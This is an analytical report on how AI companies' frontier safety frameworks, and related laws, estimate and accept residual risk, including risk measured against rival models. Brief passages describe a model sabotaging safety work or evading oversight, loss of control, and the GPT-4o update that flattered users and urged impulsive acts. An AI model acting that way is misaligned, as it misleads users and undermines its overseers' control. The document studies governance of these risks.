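Murray and colleagues argue that a capability threshold can trigger safeguards, but can't establish how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. An estimate of harm at least addresses both questions. Over several decades, the nuclear power and aviation industries moved from describing risk to quantifying it, and Murray and colleagues hope AI developers will do the same.

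Numerical estimates also make it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two of the developer's advisers disagree about releasing the model in the worked example. They might find that their estimates differ only in the number of tries each attacker gets, and they could then look at how well the company's bans work. They might never have found this difference if they had only discussed whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

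A calculation can also help a developer compare safeguards, even if nobody trusts the total it produces. For example, it can help the developer decide whether to spend money on identity checks or on a better classifier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests varying one factor at a time to see which has the greatest effect on the residual risk.

It is hard to trust because attackers don't publish accounts of their failures, and many victims keep quiet about successful attacks. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found two sources that put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey by the security company Sophos suggested at least 56%. In the version of the scenario with AI assistance, the language model's 90% range for the number of criminal groups ran from about four to 58. Estimates for biological attacks will be far less certain than these, because there are so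 few cases to learn from.

Multiplying the factors makes this worse. In the worked example, doubling the number of attempts, the share that get through and the benefit of the model's help would raise the residual risk eightfold, from 0.04 to 0.32. A developer that chooses a cautious value for every factor could produce an estimate far above the real risk. Clymer and colleagues warn that such estimates could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

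In this example, only *b* came from tests of the safeguards, but a single figure such as 0.04 also makes the whole result look like a measurement. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but recommend using them for comparisons and setting priorities. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

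That reply is convincing if the developer publishes the range and separates what it measured from what it guessed. Without a calculation, the developer would still be making assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they would persist, but nobody else could check them. The reply is weaker if the developer reports a single figure just below its limit, since a small change to any one guess could put the estimate above the limit.

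An average can also hide the risk of rare disasters. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately, because rare disasters may account for much of the expected harm from cyberattacks and experts find them hard to include when estimating an average. A decision-maker may also find the chance of losing over $10 billion in a year more useful than the average yearly loss.

Some safety engineers have a more basic objection to this kind of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises frontier AI safety cases in which developers call a system safe because they found no problems at deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because the test aircraft didn't crash. By this standard, 60 tests without a breach are a small part of what a developer should provide. It should also explain, for instance, what it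 did during training to limit the dangerous capability.

The imaginary company partly answers this objection by continuing to test after release, but its argument begins with a model that already exists. Earlier decisions could strengthen the argument considerably. If a developer filters the training data well enough to halve the benefit of the model's help, the residual risk also halves, and that reduction remains if someone gets past the classifier.

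More testing can't remove all the uncertainty, because no test of a model can measure how many people want to use it to cause mass harm. If the true number of attempts in the worked example were 160 instead of 40, the limit on the residual risk would be 0.16 instead of 0.04, but the developer's test results would be the same. The developer can still measure *b* more precisely by paying for more attempts to defeat its safeguards, and can improve its estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₀ through trials with volunteers.

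## 2025–2026: Criteria for accepting residual risk and who applies them

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs both an estimate of residual risk, such as the 0.04 extra harmful events a year in the worked example, and a criterion for accepting that risk. So far, companies have mostly based their criteria on what a model can do.

### Limits on capability and limits on risk

A developer could instead limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a developer might decide that its model must not add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion.

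Other industries have limits of this kind. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this approach. A risk limit concerns harm directly, whereas a capability threshold may turn out to concern a harmless capability. A company can also measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths per year. Without common units, it might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and not notice. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

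The main drawback is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A company that wants to launch a model may also be tempted to understate the risk instead of reducing it. Setting the limit is hard too, because someone has to decide how to weigh possible deaths against a model's benefits and the cost of safeguards.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to choose capability thresholds. The developer sets a limit, studies how the model could cause harm, and works out how capable a model without safeguards would have to be to exceed the limit. It then tests whether each new model reaches that level.

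Suppose the developer in the worked example will accept up to 0.2 extra harmful events a year. With 40 attempts a year, an unprotected model would reach that limit if it raised attackers' chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, so the developer would set its capability threshold there. The model in the example raises the chance to 3%, so its safeguards must keep at least three quarters of attackers from getting its full help. The test results meet that requirement if each attacker gets one try, but not if each gets ten.

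This seems a reasonable compromise while the estimates are uncertain. Staff still have to guess how many attackers there are, but they can debate the number before a particular launch depends on it. Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions without determining them, and rely on the limits more as estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

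### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. Many industries therefore use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit requires no further action. The company must make any risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP that originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

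Under this rule, a company typically has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a developer's residual risk is 0.04 events a year, which falls between its two limits, and each event would do $1 billion of damage. An identity check that halves the risk would prevent $20 million of expected damage a year. If the check costs $5 million a year, the developer must add it. If it costs $30 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the developer would probably still have to add it because its cost only moderately exceeds its benefit. If it costs $2 billion, the developer could reasonably refuse.

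Koessler and colleagues report criticism that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The word "grossly" does leave room for argument, as "sufficiently" does in OpenAI's framework. But ALARP, unlike capability thresholds alone, would require a developer to explain why it had left out an affordable safeguard, even if the risk was already below the upper limit.

### The European code

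A company that signs the European Commission's code of practice must set its criteria for accepting risk in advance, then apply them to its models. The code regulates the form of these criteria more than the amount of risk they allow, so two signatories can choose very different limits.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such criteria might look like for an imaginary developer. METR drew mainly on the code, but warns that the draft may not fully comply with it. For each major risk, the developer defines capability tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when its models will reach the higher tiers.

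The criteria for the biology tier are unusually concrete. The developer presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. Before releasing the model, the developer must check that thousands of hours of expert attacks fail to find a universal jailbreak. It also must not publish the weights. An outsider could tell whether a company had kept these commitments, but METR cautions that the safeguards in its draft may not be enough for their tiers.

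The code also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The source of the risk:** the model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because users connect it to better tools.
- **The assessment:** testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do.
- **The safeguards:** attackers may find ways to get around them or switch them off.

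These uncertainties can compound. Suppose a developer's limit is 0.2 harmful events a year and its estimate is 0.1. If each of the three uncertainties could raise the risk by half, the true figure could be 0.1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 0.34. To stay within the limit even then, the developer would need an estimate below about 0.06. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds.

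If the company can't reduce an unacceptable risk enough, it has to halt the deployment. If it goes ahead, it must give its reasons in a model report. OpenAI plans to revise its reports for models under the EU's AI Act if something, such as further training or a serious incident, materially undermines those reasons. For its most capable models, it will also consider a revision every six months. It can skip this if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which makes sense only if that release happens on time.

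### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use internally. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. But the act doesn't limit how much risk a developer may accept.

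A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Developers will have to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but they will still decide how much risk is acceptable.

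### Google's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets out the whole sequence from inherent risk to acceptance. Google published it in April 2026.

Google assesses a model's inherent risk by comparing the model with Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It also tests later versions if they are meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

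It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, because a model might otherwise cross a critical level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but Google can move the alert threshold instead if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

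If a model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, Google considers its risk acceptable. Otherwise, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The rules for accepting residual risk depend on whether that risk comes from misuse or from a model's ability to do AI research.

| | Misuse | AI research |
|---|---|---|
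| Example of a critical level | Gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help with CBRN weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| When residual risk must be acceptable | Before external deployment | Before external deployment and high-risk internal deployment |
| Main considerations | Effectiveness of safeguards, scale of deployment, other public models, past incidents | Effectiveness of safeguards, scale of deployment, the model's tendencies, past incidents |
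| Recommended protection of the weights | Level 2+ | Level 3 or 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, with Google's own additions to level 2. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves.

The rule for internal use differs because a model that automates AI research can do harm without leaving the company. It might sabotage safety work or speed up development until people can no longer supervise that development properly. High-risk internal deployment includes using a model to automate AI research or build security systems. Google thinks background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of misuse by its own employees.

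Google can also count weaker safeguards on competitors' models as a reason to accept a misuse risk, but it does not list this consideration for AI research. In both cases, it does not require acceptable deployment safeguards before developing a model further, although it requires adequate security for the weights.

One of Google's critical levels for AI research comes rather late. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress is substantially faster than in the past as a result. By then, some of the change that Google wants to manage has already happened. The alert threshold could give earlier warning, but only if staff can recognise the acceleration as it begins. Google plans to use its own research progress as evidence, which is sensible because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does.

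Google can also accept a lower security level than it recommends if it judges the existing protection adequate or decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It doesn't specify how large those benefits must be.

Google will accept a deployment if safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", but its framework gives no figure for that level. Google also aims to balance safety with innovation. The framework is therefore more specific about the evidence than about the standard the evidence has to meet.

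### OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers many of the same topics. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own rules on the most serious risks.

OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The second and third tiers for cyberattacks and CBRN roughly match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for all three risks, which comes closer to assessing risk directly than a pure capability threshold does. But it publishes no limit to compare these estimates with.

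As under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI also commits to including a safety margin. As an example, it cites its precautionary treatment of models that it can't confidently place below a threshold, which addresses uncertainty about capabilities. The European code also requires an allowance for safeguards that fail, and OpenAI doesn't explain how large that allowance should be. A company could be very cautious when assessing a model's capabilities but too confident in the classifier it relies on to make the model safe to release.

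Another gap concerns harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, for which OpenAI has no measurable tiers. The company argues that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing before it. This may be right, since the effect of an influence operation depends on how many accounts spread a message as well as how persuasive the message is. But monitoring can't provide a criterion for deciding whether to launch the model. Google has a critical level for manipulation, although it calls that level exploratory.

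The two companies also treat internal use differently. OpenAI applies its governance framework to models it has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases, when they might circumvent oversight. Google's rules for AI research cover any high-risk internal deployment.

### Who decides

Because "acceptable" leaves much to judgement, it matters who decides and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The table follows the descriptions of the companies' 2025 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, except for Google, where it uses version 3.1.

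| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board, which can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Staff and, in some cases, outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receive the reports |
| Google | Internal and external experts, as needed | An "appropriate governance function" | Not specified |
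| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not specified |

OpenAI has the clearest chain of authority. Its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions and demand information, and the board can order a different course of action. In Europe, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversees systemic risks. OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if that board objected to a release the American company had approved.

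At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving deployments and ensuring that the company followed its policy. Staff could report violations to this officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, received the deployment decision and supporting reports before a launch. Its members could then object, but receiving these documents did not give them a veto. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so current arrangements may differ.

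Google describes legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but it doesn't say who accepts the residual risk. An outsider can't tell whether the head of a product team could overrule a safety reviewer, though the company may well have clear internal rules.

Independent challenge is rare across the industry. Seven of the twelve companies in the study, including OpenAI and Meta, made no mention of internal auditors checking their management of AI risk. Most also had no executive responsible specifically for risk. If the people who decide whether a model is safe are also responsible for its commercial success, they have a reason to interpret uncertain evidence favourably.

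### The GPT-4o update

In a less severe case, OpenAI overruled its testers when it updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was overly sycophantic. It flattered users and could validate their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI later explained that its automated tests had looked good and that a trial with a small number of users suggested people liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

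OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the only warning came from people who had talked to the model. The trial with users may even have hidden the problem, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even if it could not measure them precisely and other results were good.

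The case is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles catastrophic risks, because the Preparedness Framework did not track sycophancy. But it illustrates the danger of a criterion based only on what the company has measured. A biosecurity expert who finds a model's answers worrying, but can't point to a failed test, could be in the same position as GPT-4o's testers. OpenAI undid the GPT-4o update within days, but a mistake with a more dangerous model might cause harm sooner than that.

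### Scoring the companies' frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a comparison of company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve of them against 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and phrases such as "we may consider" earn lower marks than firm promises. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One researcher proposed each score, and at least two others reviewed it.

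The scores below come from a version that the researchers revised in 2026.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
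| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, at 8%. As the bottom row shows, a company could triple the median score by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The difference from the median is largest for governance, which is encouraging because a company can appoint an auditor much sooner than it can work out how to estimate the risk of rare disasters.

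Several of the gaps bear directly on residual risk:

- No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, had defined severe harm but not how likely a severe harm could be before it would refuse to deploy.
- None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
- None showed that its safeguards would keep the residual risk within its stated tolerance once a model reached a capability threshold.
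- Most described no way to discover kinds of risk that they weren't already looking for.

The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful for improving companies' internal practice than for holding the companies to account. This seems right, because if a framework contains no limit on risk, a regulator can check whether the company held its meetings and wrote its reports, but not whether it accepted too much risk.

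The scores need some caution. The researchers took their criteria from a risk-management proposal that shares an author with the study, so a low score partly measures how far a framework is from their own ideal. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they agree.

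The study assesses what companies promise, not what they do, so a high score doesn't prove that a company is safe. A company could earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. It could also ignore its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. Reviewers who looked at other evidence have ranked companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which considers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

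### Combining several acceptable risks

Most company frameworks judge one kind of risk at a time, so a model can pass every check even if its combined risk is too high.

Suppose a developer accepts up to ten expected deaths a year from each of three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It estimates eight for each, so the model passes all three checks, but the total is 24. If the developer would not accept 24 expected deaths a year from biological weapons alone, it needs a reason to accept 24 from the three dangers combined.

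Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of a combined criterion as an open problem. The simplest method is to add the risks, perhaps weighting some more than others. This works for expected deaths, but there is no obvious way to weigh a death against a stolen election or a loss of privacy. Some of these harms are also much harder to estimate, so a developer may leave them out of the total.

The risks can also affect each other. A model that is good at hacking might help someone steal the weights of a model that knows a lot about biology. A single jailbreak might defeat the safeguards against both cyberattacks and weapons research, causing the worst outcomes to happen together. Assessing each risk separately can miss both problems unless staff look for them.

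Some industries accept an increase in one risk if a reduction in another leaves the whole system at least as safe as before. On the same reasoning, an AI developer might argue that its model helps defenders fix so many security flaws that a small increase in biological risk is acceptable. This argument is hard to accept when the people who benefit are not the people in danger. It could also be used to excuse a very large biological risk if the claimed benefits were large enough.

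A stricter rule, used in OpenAI's 2023 framework, is to refuse deployment if any one risk is unacceptable. This prevents a company from offsetting one danger against another, but it does not account for several moderate risks that add up.

A developer could combine the two approaches by setting a limit for each danger and capping the total below the sum of those limits. In the example, it might allow ten expected deaths from each danger but no more than 15 overall, and the model would fail. METR's draft similarly has the company judge the overall risk as well as each separate one. The developer would still have to decide how to handle harms it can't express as deaths or dollars, and there is not yet a generally accepted way to include them.

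## Early 2026: Comparing a release with models already available

The worked example has so far assumed that attackers can get help from only one model. If another company already offers an equally capable model that is easier to misuse, an attacker who fails with the first model can switch to the second. The first company might then argue that its release carries very little marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools.

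The idea also influences which risks companies consider. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model adds "heightened marginal risk" rather than just being an equally effective alternative to existing tools. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google published new rules that take other companies' models into account.

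### The same model under two limits

Suppose the developer in the worked example still accepts up to 0.2 extra harmful events a year. There are 40 attempts a year, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. The new model's full assistance raises that chance to 3.2%, and 40% of attackers get past its safeguards. A rival has already released a model that raises the chance to 3% and has no effective safeguards.

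| Compared with | Chance of success without the new model | Extra harmful events a year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 40 × 0.4 × 0.022 = 0.35 | No |
| The rival's model | 3% | 40 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.03 | Yes |

The model exceeds an absolute limit, which counts all the harm it could contribute to, but stays well within a marginal one. It would stay within the marginal limit even without its safeguards, because the extra harm would be only 40 × 0.002, or 0.08 events a year.

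This result depends on the rival's model being a good substitute. Suppose instead that both models raise the chance of success to 3%, and that each company's safeguards let 40% of attackers through. Some attackers blocked by one model's safeguards will get past the other's. If the safeguards fail independently, the share who get help from at least one model rises from 40% to 64%. The second release then adds about 0.19 events a year, which is only just within the limit, even though the second model is no more capable than the first.

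The rival could also repair its safeguards a week later. If nobody could misuse its model any more, the full 0.35 events would be attributable to the new model. An open-weight model is a more reliable basis for comparison because its developer can't withdraw it.

### OpenAI and Google

A developer can compare its model with others when it decides whether the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, or later, when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Google use a fixed baseline to decide whether safeguards are needed. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google measures how much harm its misuse could add compared with a world without generative AI. A model therefore can't drop below their thresholds just because rivals have caught up. Both companies can consider other models when they judge residual risk.

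OpenAI's 2025 framework has a provision for cases where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and doesn't apply comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

- The adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
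- OpenAI keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than the other company, but it doesn't guarantee much protection. If the other company has no safeguards, a mediocre classifier would meet the condition.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement, so the group could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

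Google compares a release with models already available as an ordinary part of its decisions about misuse. It reasons that if similar public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Its framework doesn't require it to disclose when it relies on this reasoning, or to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the similar models. Google can also accept weaker protection against theft of the weights if it matches the protection other companies give similar models.

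Google doesn't list this factor for automated AI research. That makes sense because a model that sabotages work inside Google does the same damage regardless of what other companies have released.

### Meta's two frameworks

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta built the comparison into its thresholds by basing them on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop development.

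Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* pointed out that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear if another model would enable the same attack. Read literally, the word could mean that neither of two equally dangerous models meets the threshold, because the other exists.

Meta replaced this standard in April 2026. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classifies a model as high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of the company's catastrophic scenarios, meaning that the model would be a material factor. Several models can be material factors in the same attack, so a rival's release no longer easily exempts a model from the high-risk category. The word "uniquely" remains only in one part of the definition of critical risk.

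Meta also changed which models the framework covers. The first version covered models that exceeded the most advanced ones available, so a model that only equalled them could fall outside it. The new version covers any model likely to match one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

Meta still compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and elsewhere. Staff choose these models, test them, and publish the results alongside the new model's. They use the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests. The framework does not appear to let Meta weaken its safeguards just because a competitor has weak ones.

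The new framework looks more permissive in another respect. Meta changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change for critical models may be smaller than it looks, because the old "Stop" rule applied only to risks that Meta could not mitigate. In both cases, safeguards must now reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which a model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios.

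As an example of the evidence it would accept, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. These figures are unusually specific, and anyone with the test could check whether a model meets them. They don't depend on competitors' models, but they are still undemanding, because a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack and meet them. Meta may raise the figures for more dangerous models.

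### What replaced Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever other companies were doing. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 under this policy.

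Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

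The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that such teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse, and to help governments prepare. It will try to follow its industry recommendations, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

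Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for improving the company's safeguards. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but doesn't consider them hard commitments. Its firmer promises about delay depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
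| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction in risk |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises do not cover perhaps the most likely situation, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one has weak safeguards. Companies would also be most tempted to make a marginal comparison in that situation. The bar for "highly capable" is high too. For now, Anthropic judges it by whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not trigger either promise to delay.

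Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company can still choose to pause, after readers had found the wording unclear. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations the table doesn't cover. An outsider could not easily show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

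*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it won't keep. But it warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic's decision would have helped make its concern about competitors' weak commitments more justified.

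### What a Risk Report must estimate

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

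Anthropic describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the policy doesn't prescribe a unit or a method. A report that described the risk as "low" and explained why would seem to comply. It would be much harder to compare with another company's report than one that estimated the number of harmful events per year.

The policy requires more if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry's models high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other models. The report must then cover:

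- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', now and in future
- how this comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its existing models available or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi described this candour as the reports' key aim. In the invented example, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the 0.35 events as well as the 0.03.

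The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report. If the marginal comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust previously only received the documents, so this gives it a new veto in these cases. None of the other companies' marginal-risk provisions includes a similar check.

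Outside review is more limited. Version 3.0 requires it only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the published report that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers.

The reports aren't timed to model releases. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion, usually shorter than a full report, of how that model changes the analysis.

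### Weighing the benefits

A developer can also justify a residual risk by showing that the model does enough good. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and one with knowledge of pathogens can speed up work on vaccines. Meta says these benefits are hard to measure because they can take years to appear and a discovery usually has several causes. Its framework requires the company to consider benefits, but provides no formula for weighing them and no exception for a dangerous model that is especially useful.

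A developer that measures marginal risk should also measure marginal benefits. Suppose each harmful event in the example costs $1 billion, and the new model would save hospitals $500 million a year compared with having no AI. The rival's model already saves them $480 million a year, so the new model's marginal benefit is $20 million a year.

| Comparison | Benefit a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|
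| Both measured against no AI | $500 million | $352 million |
| Both measured against the rival's model | $20 million | $32 million |
| Benefit against no AI, harm against the rival's model | $500 million | $32 million |

The release looks worthwhile in the first row and harmful in the second. In the third row it looks excellent, but only because the developer has counted benefits that hospitals already had. None of the company frameworks explicitly rules out this mistake.

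Anthropic may also count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. This could be real if working on the most capable models improves the research. But the same argument would support almost any release that kept Anthropic competitive, and outsiders have no good way to measure the benefit.

Google's framework explicitly lets the company waive its recommended security for a dangerous model's weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

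This allowance applies only to Google's security rules. A model that has reached a critical level for misuse must also have deployment safeguards that make the residual risk acceptable. That is difficult for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. But Google could argue that the marginal risk is low because similar open-weight models are already available. Together, the two provisions could justify publishing a model that would fail an absolute limit on risk.

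Publishing the weights also affects later decisions by other companies, because they can cite the published model as evidence that their own releases add little risk.

### Should rivals' models count?

The case for counting models already available is strongest when withholding a new one would achieve almost nothing. If the developer in the example withheld its model, attackers would use the rival's, and the decision would prevent one harmful event about every 30 years. Legitimate users would lose whatever the new model does better. Some of them might also move to the rival, as would some attackers the developer could otherwise have caught. Google recognises a similar problem, noting that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. In the longer term, if only careless companies stay at the frontier, careful ones will have less influence over how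 the technology develops.

These are serious arguments, although the companies that make them also profit from releasing models.

The main objection is that each company's marginal risk can be close to zero while their combined risk is large. Suppose two companies each offer an unprotected model that raises attackers' chance of success to 3%. If either company withdraws its model, attackers use the other, and there are still 1.2 harmful events a year, so both companies can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero. If both withdrew, there would be only 0.4 events a year. Together, the two models cause 0.8 events a year that neither company's calculation includes.

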